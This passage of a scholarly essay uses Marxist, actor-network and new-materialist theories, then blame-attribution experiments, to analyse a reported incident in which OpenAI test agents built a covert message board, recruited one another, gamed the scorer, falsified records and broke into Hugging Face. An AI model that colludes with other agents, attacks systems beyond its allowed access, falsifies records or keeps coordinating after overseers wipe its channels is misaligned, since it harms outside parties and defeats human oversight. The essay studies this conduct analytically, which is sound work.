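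This is plausible, but neither report gives the reason for resuming so soon. OpenAI says the incident-response leaders did not realise that the message board existed or how much the communication between agents mattered. That ignorance would explain the decision as well as haste does, though a Marxist could ask whether anyone had time to find out. The tasks were impossible because of a fault in the test, not because of competition, and a public laboratory that used the same test might have had the same accident.

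It helps to ask whether a power would survive a change of owner. The agents' ability to organise would, since a cooperative running the same models on the same tasks would probably have seen a message board too. But its members might not have launched tens of thousands of agents the day after repairing a break-in. A Marxist who blamed capital for the message board itself would be attributing a technical power to property relations, the reverse of the mistake Marx called fetishism.

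Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* is not a Marxist text, but it comes closest to the traditional Marxist view that machines form no purposes. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and its test is whether something can refuse a task because of its own values. It argues that real agents given an absurd task would have questioned it, and would have broken out in order to be free. It adds that a person has to overcome something in herself to carry out an absurd order, while these systems had nothing to overcome. Some of the models did refuse, but the article attributes this to statistical variation, because the same models joined in on other runs.

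The argument works well against the idea of a rebellion, but it assumes that any real agent would want to be free, and a contented clerk is a real agent who doesn't. The point about refusals is less decisive than it looks, because the agents that refused and the ones that joined had seen different messages and tried different things beforehand. People also act differently in different circumstances, and we don't conclude from this that they have no values. Still, a handful of refusals among hundreds of agents is thin evidence that the models had values.

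A Marxist would next ask who approved the restart on 7 July, what deadlines they faced, and whether anyone who wanted a longer pause had the power to insist on one. Wijk and colleagues could not pursue this because OpenAI's safeguards and its response were outside the agreed scope. The Marxist description does not explain why some agents joined and others didn't. All the agents belonged to the same company under the same competitive pressure, but only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands used the board. The difference came from which tasks they had, how long they could run and whether they came across the notes.

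### An actor-network description

Latour died in 2022, so this actor-network description applies his and Callon's terms to the facts in the two reports. OpenAI's programme was for a lone agent to solve one task by one route and receive a score, and the company built this into its instructions and barriers. The agents' anti-programme had been developing for weeks. In May, agents in training had begun leaving notes in the shared store, starting with a request for a missing file. When OpenAI rebuilt the store in July, it wiped the messages and blocked the routes the agents had used to take control. Within two days, agents had found another way to leave notes, an escalation like the one Latour's hotel manager faced.

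Callon's four moments of translation fit the growth of the board closely. In the problematisation, the first agent's request for ideas defined its problem as one that others might share. The agents soon settled on a common need, to get past the scorer, and using the board became the way to meet it, as research on anchoring had been for the fishermen and scientists of St Brieuc. In the interessement, the board came between each agent and the task OpenAI had given it. The founder, whose own run was nearing its end, passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and much more time left.

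The newcomer did much of the enrolling. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. It appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little time left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing. One agent promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. It gave way when another agent told it that its score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others. As for mobilisation, a few coordinators came to speak for a collective of hundreds. During the attack they sorted the others into "lanes", each with its part of the work.

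An agent that OpenAI had launched to pass a test could therefore end up deliberately failing it to help the other agents. This is better evidence for Latour's goal translation than his example of an angry man with a gun, because the agents left notes from before and after their goals changed. But OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents, and one of its researchers suggested to Wijk and colleagues that this might explain why the agents accepted one another's requests. If so, the goal was less new than it seems.

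Some agents on the board also dissented. Apart from the agent that stayed out of the attack, one vetoed another's request to email a stranger for access to some data, because it would mean manipulating a real person. The agent that had asked for permission dropped the idea.

An actor-network theorist would give a large part to the scorer that the agents feared, although it did not exist. It resembles le Petit Bertrand, the figure on the roasting spit at Beaune who seems to turn the meat. The agents treated the scorer as the source of their difficulty, so it was an actor in Latour's sense. But their behaviour changed because of the paper that had led them to expect it. Without the paper, they would probably have handed in their codes on the first night and finished.

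The shared store kept messages after the agents that wrote them had stopped, so new agents could pick up where others had left off, learn the local rules about who was in charge of a job, and see which experiments had failed. By 13 July some agents were signing their messages, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another. The store gave agents that ran for a few days at most the kind of stability that, in Latour's account, human societies get from objects and baboon societies lack.

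The actor-network account also includes people. On 27 June a monitoring tool sent a warning to the staff on call, who responded by advising that the run could continue, and the leaders who might have stopped it never learned about a message board. An actor-network theorist would trace the warning from one person to the next to find where it stopped being treated as a warning. She would also ask what stopped the coordinators' runs on 12 July, because that did more to end the attack than anyone's decision to end it.

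Collins and Yearley's question about the scallops also applies to the agents, because somebody has to speak for them. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them enormously long. They read a small part and left most of the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about five per cent of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. The researchers agreed seven questions with OpenAI, six of them close to ones they had already published. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although the researchers say that any removal important to their conclusions is marked with a note. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted outside investigators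 to be as independent as the American agency that investigates transport accidents.

The actor-network description does not explain why OpenAI, rather than a university, had tens of thousands of agents to run. A researcher who followed the connections far enough would reach Amazon and SoftBank, but the method would give her no reason to think they mattered more than the ExploitGym paper.

### A new-materialist description

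Bennett's account of the 2003 blackout is the obvious model for a new-materialist description. She and Barad worked out their ideas on power cuts and physics experiments, so this description extends them to a case they did not discuss in those books. The assemblage behind the attack included the two models, the shared store, the faulty tasks, the paper about the test, software with flaws its makers had not noticed, on-call staff, and Hugging Face's computers. Nobody in OpenAI's offices planned the break-in, and no single agent could have managed all of it.

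OpenAI's figures show how much even a list of test tasks can matter in an assemblage. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when they had longer to work on a task. A fault in the list, combined with plenty of time, did more to fill the board than any goal the agents started with.

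OpenAI's explanation is rather like Bennett's. The company blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. FirstEnergy said something similar after the blackout. An owner has an obvious reason to like an explanation with many causes, although OpenAI also describes in some detail how its training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

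One of OpenAI's later experiments supports the idea that the effects belonged to the whole assemblage. The company measured how often a model attacked surrounding systems during ExploitGym, first with the sparse instructions used for research and then with the instructions and software its customers get. The second setup could reduce the rate of attacks more than a hundredfold. These results are preliminary, they come from the company that makes the model, and Wijk and colleagues did not check them. If they hold, the model's weights alone don't explain the attack, and some members of the assemblage, such as the instructions, seem to matter far more than others.

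Barad's question is where the boundary around "the agent" was drawn and who drew it. OpenAI drew it around a single run, meaning one copy of a model with its own task, computer environment and time allowance. By that count, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. But copies of one model share the same weights, and about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of the research model, so counting models instead of runs would give two attackers. The agents also drew boundaries, writing of "peers" and "the collective". Those with identical tasks called themselves exact duplicates and formed teams.

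Commentators have drawn the boundary of the agent more widely. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, counts three "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI between May and July, each new one forming after the company had wiped out the last. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* warns against taking the human analogy too far. In Barad's terms, each way of counting is an agential cut that determines what needs explaining. If we count seven hundred cooperating agents, we have to explain why they trusted one another, but if we count only two models, the same cooperation looks more like one program leaving notes for itself.

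Intra-action describes some of what happened on the board well. Two copies of the research model with the same task differed only in how long they could run. Once they found the board, one became the founder and the other its successor, and other agents became recruiters, volunteers and coordinators. The agents acquired names, often taken from their tasks, because they needed to answer one another. But Barad's strong claim, that related parties first become distinct through the relation, goes too far. Each agent had its own task and time limit before it met the others, so the agents were already separate when they took on roles there.

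The investigators' choice of dates also made a cut, in Barad's sense. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the official start, but nearly all their data came from that one week. From that week alone, it seems the agents invented the message board in response to tasks they could not do. If the period includes May, when agents in training were already leaving notes, the board seems more like a habit that OpenAI's training had strengthened. Barad would count the choice of dates as part of the apparatus, along with the glass plate and the cigar in the Stern-Gerlach experiment.

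New materialists would then want to vary the arrangement. They could ask OpenAI to run the same models on solvable tasks only, with less time, or without a shared store, and see which change prevented a message board from forming. Someone with Puzio's interests would also want to know about the computers and electricity that let tens of thousands of agents run for days, which the two reports barely mention. The description leaves out the agents' reasoning. It treats an agent that asked whether the attack was ethical, and carried on because others were doing it, the same way it treats a faulty task. It also includes the people who decided to restart the test, but nothing in the idea of an assemblage prompts anyone to ask what they hoped to gain.

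### Changing the facts

If the facts had been different, some of these descriptions would have to change and others would hardly notice.

The Marxist description would be simpler if a manager at OpenAI had ordered the agents to break into Hugging Face. The agents would then be to the manager roughly what machines are to a mill owner, and the purpose would plainly be a person's. Marxists would still say that competition explains why a manager might give such an order, and that firing one manager would leave the competitive pressure in place.

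The actor-network description would have to be reversed. The attack would now be OpenAI's programme, and the resistance of Hugging Face's staff and software would be the anti-programme. The agent that stayed out would be a dissident from its employer's orders, whereas in the real event it was one of the few that followed them. New materialists would have to revise less. Bennett could add the manager to the assemblage and say that he still depended on everything else in it, although it would be odd to say that the break-in had no doer. For Barad, the agents would be part of the manager who used them, like Bohr's stick when the man grips it firmly.

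In the second variation, the scoring rewards the attack, which is partly what happened. The attack earned nothing on ExploitGym itself, since a correct code was enough. But earlier training had rewarded the models for getting at things they were not supposed to reach, and OpenAI found that this behaviour increased over part of that training. Agents had also learned to share information through improvised channels, and the more serious cases rose sharply. OpenAI remarks that users sometimes want the model to find a shortcut, so it is hard to draw the line during training.

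If the test had also given marks for breaking into Hugging Face, a Marxist would compare OpenAI to a factory that puts up safety notices but pays by the piece. Workers there learn to ignore the notices because dangerous methods earn them more. This would strengthen the Marxist account, because OpenAI's own measure of success would have produced the harm. It would also weaken any claim that the agents had acted against OpenAI.

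An actor-network theorist would find the programme and the anti-programme inside the same company, with the instructions supporting one and the scorer supporting the other, as if a hotel manager asked guests to return their keys and gave a prize to those who lost them. For Barad, the scorer would help to constitute the agent, because the agent's dispositions would come from OpenAI's measurements of it. That is already true to some extent, because people who study a model after training are studying something that earlier tests have shaped. The agent and its examiner are therefore less separate than a report on a single week suggests.

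In the third variation, which is the hardest for Marxist accounts to explain, the agents pursue an aim that nobody set and hide it from OpenAI's staff. The real event came near this in two respects. Agents helped one another without instructions from any person, and some described this as altruistic. They also falsified records, but as far as the investigators could tell they did so to fool the automated scorer, and they seldom wrote about deceiving people. Wijk and colleagues add that their searches could have missed clearer examples. Training in collaboration and the aim of passing can account for most of what the agents did.

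The case would be harder for a Marxist if the agents had wanted to keep running after the test ended, had used Hugging Face's computers to do so, and had written false notes to reassure the staff. She could still say that OpenAI owned the agents, that past labour had produced them, and that competition explained why OpenAI had not looked more closely. But she could no longer trace the agents' aim to a person's purpose. She might call it an accidental product of training, but people also get many of their aims by accident from their upbringing, and those aims are still their own. Marx's contrast between the architect and the bee would then be hard to defend. Kjøsen and Villarreal would have less to revise, because they allow that a machine might one day do whatever a worker does. Marcus would lose his small comfort, and the agents would meet, or at least appear to meet, the test of agency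 proposed in Social Europe.

The other descriptions would change little. Callon's terms already cover agents whose goals shift as others recruit them, and would apply to secret goals in the same way. Bennett's assemblage would have the same members. Striano would have something new to explain, since he says little about where an AI system's goals come from. Actor-network theorists would have trouble with their method, even if their terms still applied, because they follow the traces that actants leave, and agents that had set out to deceive the staff would have left false traces.

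## Whether each theory can tell an AI agent from a door-closer

Even if OpenAI's agents had formed a secret aim of their own, an actor-network theorist or a new materialist could have described the attack in much the same terms. Critics see this as a general weakness, because a theory that counts anything that makes a difference as an actant classes an AI agent with Latour's door-closer and adds little more. The Marxist denial that machines act seems to have the opposite fault, because it classes the agent with a power loom and would do so whatever the agent did.

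### Six devices

The table below applies the four senses of agency to six devices. The automatic loom replaces an empty bobbin by itself and stops if a thread breaks. The chat model answers questions and has no tools, whereas the AI agent has tools and can work for hours on one instruction.

| Device | Makes a difference | Goal-directed behaviour | Intentional action | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
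| Door-closer | Yes | No; it pushes in the same way whatever is in the doorway | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, by one fixed rule | No | No |
| Automatic loom | Yes | Slightly; it replaces a bobbin but can't mend a thread | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, within the rules of chess | Disputed | No |
| Chat model | Yes | Partly; it revises an answer if the user objects | Disputed | No |
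| AI agent | Yes | Yes; it changes methods when one fails | Disputed, with the most evidence in favour | No |

All six devices make a difference and none is accountable, so goal-directed behaviour is the main criterion that can separate them. Neither actor-network theory nor Marxism uses it in its standard definition of agency. Actor-network theorists count all six as actors because each makes a difference, while most Marxists count none because none acts on purpose. Hornborg also excludes all six, because none is alive, but includes the dog. Bennett would find vitality in all six. Striano does better, since his idea of a reflexive machine separates the thermostat from a chess program that learns from its own games.

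Marx does distinguish among machines, but by their relation to workers. In the factory, he writes, the machine makes use of the worker. An automatic loom that sets a weaver's pace does this, and a door-closer does not. An AI agent that books a manager's train tickets is her instrument, but if it assigns jobs to call-centre staff and times them, they work at its pace. This distinction matters a great deal to the staff, but it depends on how the firm uses the agent, not on what the agent can do.

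### Symmetry as a method

Actor-network theorists can reply, as Callon would, that symmetry is only a rule for describing things. The German sociologist Werner Rammert (2007) also treats it as a principle of method in *Technografie trifft Theorie*.

The reply is fair if the shared vocabulary can express the difference. Latour's closest term is the anti-programme, which here means behaviour that runs against what the managers want. It fits both the door-closer in Paris that "went on strike" and the agents that left notes in OpenAI's shared store. But the door-closer had simply stopped working, whereas the agents were making progress by another route. Describing that contrast requires the idea of goal-directed behaviour, which Latour's terms don't include. An observer can add it without breaking the rule of symmetry, because she can block one route for a person, a dog or a program and see whether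 it finds another.

### Levels of agency

Rammert and his colleague Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer tried to supply the missing terms. They argued that treating every device as an actor and reserving action for conscious humans both settle the matter by definition, before anyone has looked at a machine. They proposed three levels instead. At the lowest, a thing brings about a change. At the middle level, it can also do otherwise, and at the highest, people explain what it does by its intentions. The door-closer stays at the lowest level, while the AI agent is well into the middle one and is often described in the terms of the highest. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer ask when and how people come to use such terms, and leave aside whether machines can really act.

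Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, offers a finer scale for technical objects alone:

- *passive* instruments, which move only if something else moves them, such as a hammer
- *semi-active* apparatus, which does one thing by itself, such as a record-player
- *re-active* systems, which use feedback, such as adaptive heating
- *pro-active* systems, which start their own programs, such as the stabiliser in a car
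- *co-operative* systems, whose parts coordinate themselves, such as mobile robots or a smart home

Rammert uses brakes to illustrate his levels of activity. A simple mechanical brake is a tool, and adding a small motor makes it semi-active. It becomes re-active when an instrument measures the result and feeds it back. The brakes on high-speed trains are pro-active because they monitor the train and start by themselves, and if the brakes on different wheels also communicate, the system is co-operative. Rammert thinks ordinary mechanical terms are enough for the two or three lowest levels, so he would not call Latour's door-closer an agent.

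Rammert's scale separates the door-closer from the AI agent, but it puts some very different devices on the same level. A chess program may beat any human player, yet it seems to rank level with the heating because it waits for its opponent's move and then responds. The agents that organised the attack on Hugging Face share the top level with a train's brakes, because Rammert was grading how far a device starts and coordinates its own activity, and brakes rank high by that standard.

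Rammert's explanation of when to speak of agency is more precise than his scale. He writes that it makes sense when parts of a system search for information to guide their behaviour, and even more when they change the frame of action that someone gave them. Brakes collect readings but never leave their frame, which is stopping the train. OpenAI's agents left theirs when they gave up on the tasks and targeted the scorer. Rammert also compares software agents to business agents and spies, who serve a principal's general aims and choose the means themselves. This fits an AI agent that behaves as intended, but it doesn't help with one that chooses a means its principal has forbidden.

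Scholars have continued to use the approach since language models arrived. Schrape (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, also uses five levels of agency to discuss current AI, and Rammert (2025), in *Distributed Agency & Digital Technology*, presents his programme as a successor to actor-network theory.

### The bacterium and the language model

Rammert grades devices by what they do. Barandiaran and Almendros ask what kind of thing is doing it, and their standard is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium continually makes its own parts and the membrane around them, and it would fall apart if it stopped. Sugar is therefore good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone thinks. The bacterium also moves itself towards the sugar. Barandiaran and Almendros add that something can serve a being's goals without being its action, as when a nurse helps a patient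 by turning him over in bed.

On their account, a language model doesn't qualify as an agent, first because it is hard to say which object the agent would be. It might be the text passing through, the fixed operations that transform it, or the hardware. The operations don't produce themselves, and the hardware persists whether or not it is processing anything. The model's standards of success also come from outside it, from an error measure that its developers chose.

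As evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros say that models can find mistakes in their earlier output when asked but never notice them unprompted. That is out of date for AI agents, which work from error messages and often correct themselves. Their deeper point still holds, because ExploitGym was a test, not a training run, so a copy that failed it lost nothing and the model's weights did not change. Hundreds of agents worked for days to protect a score that could not help or harm them. Barandiaran and Almendros could take this as a sign that the standard was never the agents' own. But people also care about results that make no difference to their survival, such as who wins a card game.

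Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish a chat model from an AI agent. A bare model only reacts to its prompt. To make an agent, developers add stored notes, plans, checks on the model's own work, tools and other agents to consult. The model then produces much of the text it reacts to next, and so influences its own later behavior. They compare the agent to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself by notes and photographs. They still group the AI agent with machines, because notes don't give it a stake in what happens to it.

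They also use *operation* for what a machine performs, *action* for what a living agent performs, and *task* for both. This lets us say that the AI agents carried out the task of breaking into Hugging Face while leaving open whether they acted.

By their standard, a bacterium is an agent though it plans nothing, while a program that can plan for days is not. Readers who think acting means drawing conclusions about the world and behaving accordingly will find this perverse, and Barandiaran and Almendros concede that on such a view it is hard to deny that language models are agents. They suggest that the lack of self-made norms may be a safety feature, since a being that makes its own norms can revolt. The attack on Hugging Face makes this less reassuring, because the agents involved had no norms of their own by the same standard.

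### Agency as something other people grant

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle of the University of Warwick hold that agency arises when others treat something as answerable for what it does, and that nobody will find it by inspecting a device, however closely. They follow the linguistic anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency along two dimensions. *Flexibility* is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and foresee how others will react. *Accountability* covers being praised or blamed and having a right or duty to act.

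Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent that AI researchers published between 1993 and 1997. All six include control and the ability to design behaviour for a purpose. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any part of accountability, namely the duty to return a favour. So when researchers call a model "increasingly agentic", Timaite and Castelle argue that those researchers have left out half the concept and tried to measure the rest. Timaite and Castelle would object to Rammert's levels for the same reason.

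Their own test is a set of questions for the people who use AI agents. Would you blame the agent for a failure, and would blaming it do any good? Would you expect it to answer for itself? Would you give it a present and expect one back? They think the questions still sound absurd, but they accept that the answers could change, and point out that California has both granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars to operate.

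On this view, a door-closer and an AI agent differ if people treat them differently, which they do. The theory is less helpful for judging whether people are right to treat them differently. Visitors to the old hospital at Beaune could believe that le Petit Bertrand turns the roast, but their belief would not make him turn it. The attack poses the reverse problem, because the agents recruited, planned and broke in while nobody at OpenAI was treating them as the attackers.

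The agents also treated one another as answerable, as when one held another to its promise to join an experiment. Timaite and Castelle could rule that a promise between programs doesn't count, since they quote the sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues, who say that "not all entities can grant agency". They would then have to explain why humans can grant agency and programs can't. The obvious explanations refer to what humans are like as individuals, which is the kind of answer they wanted to avoid. They might say that the power to grant agency also comes from a community.

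Their criticism of experiments on deceptive AI is stronger. If a researcher tells a model that it wants to achieve something, and only deceit will achieve it, she has written into the prompt the intention that she later finds in the output. This criticism doesn't apply to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had instructed the agents to stay on one route.

### Who sets the purpose

Marxists can reply more simply that making a machine more complex doesn't change who sets its purpose. Looms have gained motors, automatic bobbins and computer control, but the mill's owner still decides what to weave. The chess program supports this reply, because people gave it the aim of winning even though nobody at the company knows which move it will make next.

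The reply is hard to reconcile with Marx's example of the architect. A client usually decides that there will be a house, where it will stand and what it may cost, and the architect's mental plan mostly covers the means. If the test is setting the final purpose, the architect fails it, as do the AI agent and the spinner in the cotton mill. The AI agent might pass if planning the means is enough.

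A Marxist can answer that the architect serves the client's ends for the sake of his own, like the clerk who works to pay her rent. A machine's complexity might then matter, if it ever gave the machine ends of its own. Villarreal, who expects machines that can do any kind of labour, has more reason than most Marxists to ask whether it could.

### The agents that complained about their work

An experiment by the academics Alex Imas, Andy Hall and Jeremy Nguyen seemed relevant here because its AI agents began to sound like Marxists. *Overworked AI Agents Turn Marxist* (The American Minvra, 2026) dates the study to February 2026 and says people sensationalised it. The researchers' own account, *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Free Systems), is more careful than the headlines.

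They told each AI that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had it summarise a technical document according to strict rules. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four things:

- *The work.* Half the AIs had their summaries accepted quickly. The manager sent the others back for five or six rounds of revision without saying what was wrong.
- *The pay.* It was equal, or unequal because of performance, a coin toss or a bias towards a system that a human operated.
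- *The manager.* He was either respectful or curt.
- *The stakes.* Half the AIs heard that poor performers might be shut down and replaced.

Afterwards each AI rated its agreement with political statements from 1 to 7.

Repetitive work lowered the AIs' stated faith in the legitimacy of the system. Pay and the manager's manner made no big difference. The AIs' agreement changed most on the statement "Society needs radical restructuring". Only Sonnet also became noticeably more favourable to redistribution and trade unions. In the AIs' tweets and opinion pieces, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words most typical of the repetitive condition.

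The shifts were small, between 2 and 5 per cent of the scale, or at most about a third of a point. Sonnet's was the largest in standardised terms, at 0.6 standard deviations. Researchers usually call that a medium to large effect, but it is that large only because the answers varied so little between sessions.

The result about pay is hard to interpret. Human writing is full of anger about unfair wages, so one might expect a model that imitates it to react to a coin toss. But the AIs were told about pay only once, after the task, while the rejected summaries and the manager's replies filled much of the text that the model was continuing. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the monotony from the effect of the amount of text about it.

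In a follow-up of 320 sessions, the AIs also wrote a short note for a future copy of themselves. New copies read these notes and then did the easy version of the work. On average, copies with notes from the repetitive condition gave more radical answers, although the notes seldom mentioned politics. The researchers, who compare their agents to the hero of *Memento*, conclude that such attitudes can last. But the attitude lasted as a piece of text, and a company that deleted the note would presumably delete the attitude too, whereas a clerk whose manager sends her work back six times can lose her diary and still hold a grudge.

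Subhamoy Maitra, a computer scientist at the Indian Statistical Institute, gives the sceptical reading in The Wire. He says that the models repeat what people have written about bad jobs, and that humans design the functions that training optimises. He expects that a model trained mainly on management literature would praise productivity instead, a prediction that could be tested. The researchers accept much of this reading. They describe the agents as playing a role, do not claim they are conscious, and admit that the agents showed awareness of being in a study in some of their output.

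The experiment is good evidence that long, dull work changes what a model says, so a company can't learn how its agents will talk at the end of a job by testing fresh copies. It is weak evidence about the agents' aims, because the researchers asked for opinions and did not measure whether any agent worked less carefully, refused a job or sabotaged one, though they plan to look into this. The AIs also didn't have to give anything up for their opinions.

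### Whether an aim survives a change of circumstances

Testers could get better evidence by removing or changing whatever might have produced an agent's aim, such as its instructions, reward or owner, and seeing whether the agent still pursues it.

Persistence alone doesn't make an aim look like the agent's own. A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps heating the house to 20 degrees after the owner sells the house. If the dial jams, it does so even after the buyer tries to turn the thermostat down. But it can't find another way to keep the house at 20 degrees once the buyer has replaced the dial. An aim would look like the agent's own if nobody had set it and the agent found new ways to pursue it when people blocked the old ones.

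The agents that gave up their scores to help others are the obvious candidates, though their training in collaboration may explain why they helped. Testers could tell copies of the same model to ignore one another and see whether they still helped. They could then retrain the model with rewards for working alone. If the helping stopped, the old rewards probably caused it. If the agents kept helping in secret and invented new channels as testers closed the old ones, the training explanation would start to seem less convincing.

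Transferring a trained model to a new owner would not show whether its aims are its owner's. If OpenAI gave the same weights to a university, the model would behave much as before, and a Marxist could say that the company's purposes were still in it, as the *Grundrisse* finds the purposes of capital in the design of machines. A real test would need several owners, such as a company, a public laboratory and a cooperative, each training a model from scratch for its own ends. If an aim that none of them wanted appeared in all the models, it would be hard to attribute it to any of the owners.

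A negative result would settle less than a positive one, because clerks also change their aims when their pay or their boss changes, and nobody concludes that they had none. The theorists would disagree about what a positive result meant. A Marxist who relies on the architect would have to concede something, but one who relies on the theory of value would not. Timaite and Castelle would ask whether anyone had begun to hold the agent accountable. Barandiaran and Almendros would ask which aim had survived, because an agent that aimed to stay in existence would be more like the bacterium than one that was loyal to its fellow agents.

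## Whether calling a machine an actor excuses its owners

Testing whether an AI agent has aims of its own could take years, and somebody has to answer for the damage agents do in the meantime. Marxists suspect that calling agents actors helps their owners avoid responsibility. This follows from Marx's idea of fetishism, because people who credit a machine with its owner's power may also direct their anger at the machine.

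Air Canada tried this excuse before a Canadian tribunal. Its website chatbot had told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline's rules did not allow this, and it refused to refund him. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

The Marxist worry is also that people may absorb this argument from the wording of a news report, even when nobody makes it. If this worry is right, people who read that an AI acted by itself will blame the company behind it less than people who read that the company used an AI. Psychologists have run several experiments relevant to this prediction.

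### What the experiments found

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate, and said that it "was created by an artificial intelligence". Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, point out that Obvious, a Paris art collective, had chosen, printed and marketed the picture. Obvious had apparently adapted code that a 19-year-old artist, Robbie Barrat, had put online. As a Marxist would expect, Obvious got all the money even though much of the credit went to the AI.

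Epstein and colleagues then tested the wording on about 320 people online. Some read about an artist who used an AI tool to make a picture, and the rest read about an AI artist. Those who read about an AI artist held the human artist less responsible and the technologist who had written the learning algorithm more responsible. They also gave the technologist a larger share when dividing a fine or an award among the humans. Responsibility thus shifted from the AI's user to its builder, but OpenAI both built and ran its agents, so it is hard to say whether such wording would help it. The two stories also differed in how independently the AI behaved, so the wording alone may not explain the effect.

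In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) had 122 American students read about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error". In the other, the company had designed Dr. A.I., and the recommendation "was generated by" it. The students then rated the responsibility of each party, including the company, from 1 to 100.

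The company's average responsibility rating was 72 among students who read that Dr. A.I. had made an error and 69 among the others, slightly the reverse of what was predicted. Petersen and Almor thought the averages uninformative because many students had chosen exactly 50 or 100. They fitted a statistical model that allowed for each student's experience of AI, and in it students held the company less responsible when the chatbot was described as acting. If the wording had no effect, a result that strong would occur by chance about four times in a hundred. They conclude that such wording can stop even experienced people from holding AI companies accountable. One model is weak support for that conclusion when the two groups' averages and medians are almost the same. The second version also mentions the company more often, which might itself draw blame to it.

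*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports experiments on whether people blame a company less when its AI is described as humanlike. In one, 101 people read about a video service whose AI showed violent cartoons to a three-year-old. Some of them read that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. Everyone divided 100 per cent of the blame among five parties. The company received 23 per cent when its AI was Tony and 29 per cent when its AI was nameless, a difference that was only just statistically significant on a one-sided test. In another experiment, 163 people rated each party separately. Organisations whose AI had a name and a hobby received slightly more blame than the others, though this may have been chance.

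How the researcher asks about blame matters, because it is sometimes a fixed total and sometimes not. A court dividing damages among defendants can charge one less only by charging another more, but a newspaper reader can be furious with both a company and its AI. Even when the blame had to be divided, Tony received only 10 per cent of it, less than half the company's share.

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, compared a biased algorithm with a biased employee in eight studies, mostly about firms that screened out women who applied for jobs. People were less outraged by the algorithm than by a human recruiter who did the same thing, and less likely to find the firm legally liable when it used an algorithm. But in one study, 458 people rated their anger at the firm before and after they learnt of the discrimination.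 They were angrier at first with the firm that used an algorithm, and afterwards their anger at the two firms, about 65 and 60 out of 100, did not differ significantly.

In another of these studies, some participants read that the algorithm came from a software company where men ran everything and earned more than women. They were as outraged as the participants who read about a human recruiter. This should encourage Marxists, because it suggests that information about who made a machine can bring back the anger that the machine had reduced.

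The review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports a conflicting result from the service industry. When a robot's mistake cost customers money, people held the company more responsible than when an employee made the same mistake.

The clearest effect is on how much people blame users. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024) report in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* that people blame the user of a self-driving car less than the driver of an ordinary one for the same harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about an AI that hacked bank accounts. When its user had ordered the hacking, participants gave him 87 points of blame out of 100 and the AI 47. When he had only asked it to make money, and the AI chose to hack,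 they gave him 50 and the AI 74. The difference seems fair, since the second user did less wrong.

Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer in a further study of 159 people. Participants blamed the developer heavily whether the user or the AI had chosen the hacking, and the developer's scores did not differ significantly between the two stories. But the developer ran a safety test and ignored the result in one story, and never ran the test in the other, so the study can't show that an AI's independence leaves its developer's blame unchanged.

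These experiments do not establish the Marxist prediction about companies. One fitted model, one task in which participants had to divide the blame, and the judgments about legal liability support it. But the technologist received more blame, as did the company when its robot erred, and the measure of anger at the firm also counts against the prediction. All the experiments used short, mostly invented stories, and people may judge a break-in at their own health service differently.

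### Bennett, Barad and Latour on blame

Bennett comes closest to admitting what Marxists suspect, that calling a machine an actor helps excuse its owners. She writes in *Vibrant Matter* that her view of agency does "attenuate the blame game", because she thinks no individual can bear full responsibility for effects that many people and things helped to produce. She also distrusts a politics that looks for single culprits to punish, because it makes vengeance seem legitimate. She still wants people to look for the sources of harm, and thinks her theory gives them more places to look.

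For Bennett, a person's responsibility lies partly in how she responds to the assemblages she belongs to, for instance by leaving one that is likely to do harm. This could help an engineer at OpenAI decide what to do, but it is less useful to the victims of the agents' break-ins, who did not knowingly join any assemblage and want to know who owes them compensation.

At the end of her chapter on the blackout, Bennett asks whether it would be better to acknowledge the agency of things or to understate it in the hope of making particular people more accountable. She leaves this to political judgement. In asking the question, she assumes that understating the agency of things would make people more accountable, and the experiments give that assumption only patchy support.

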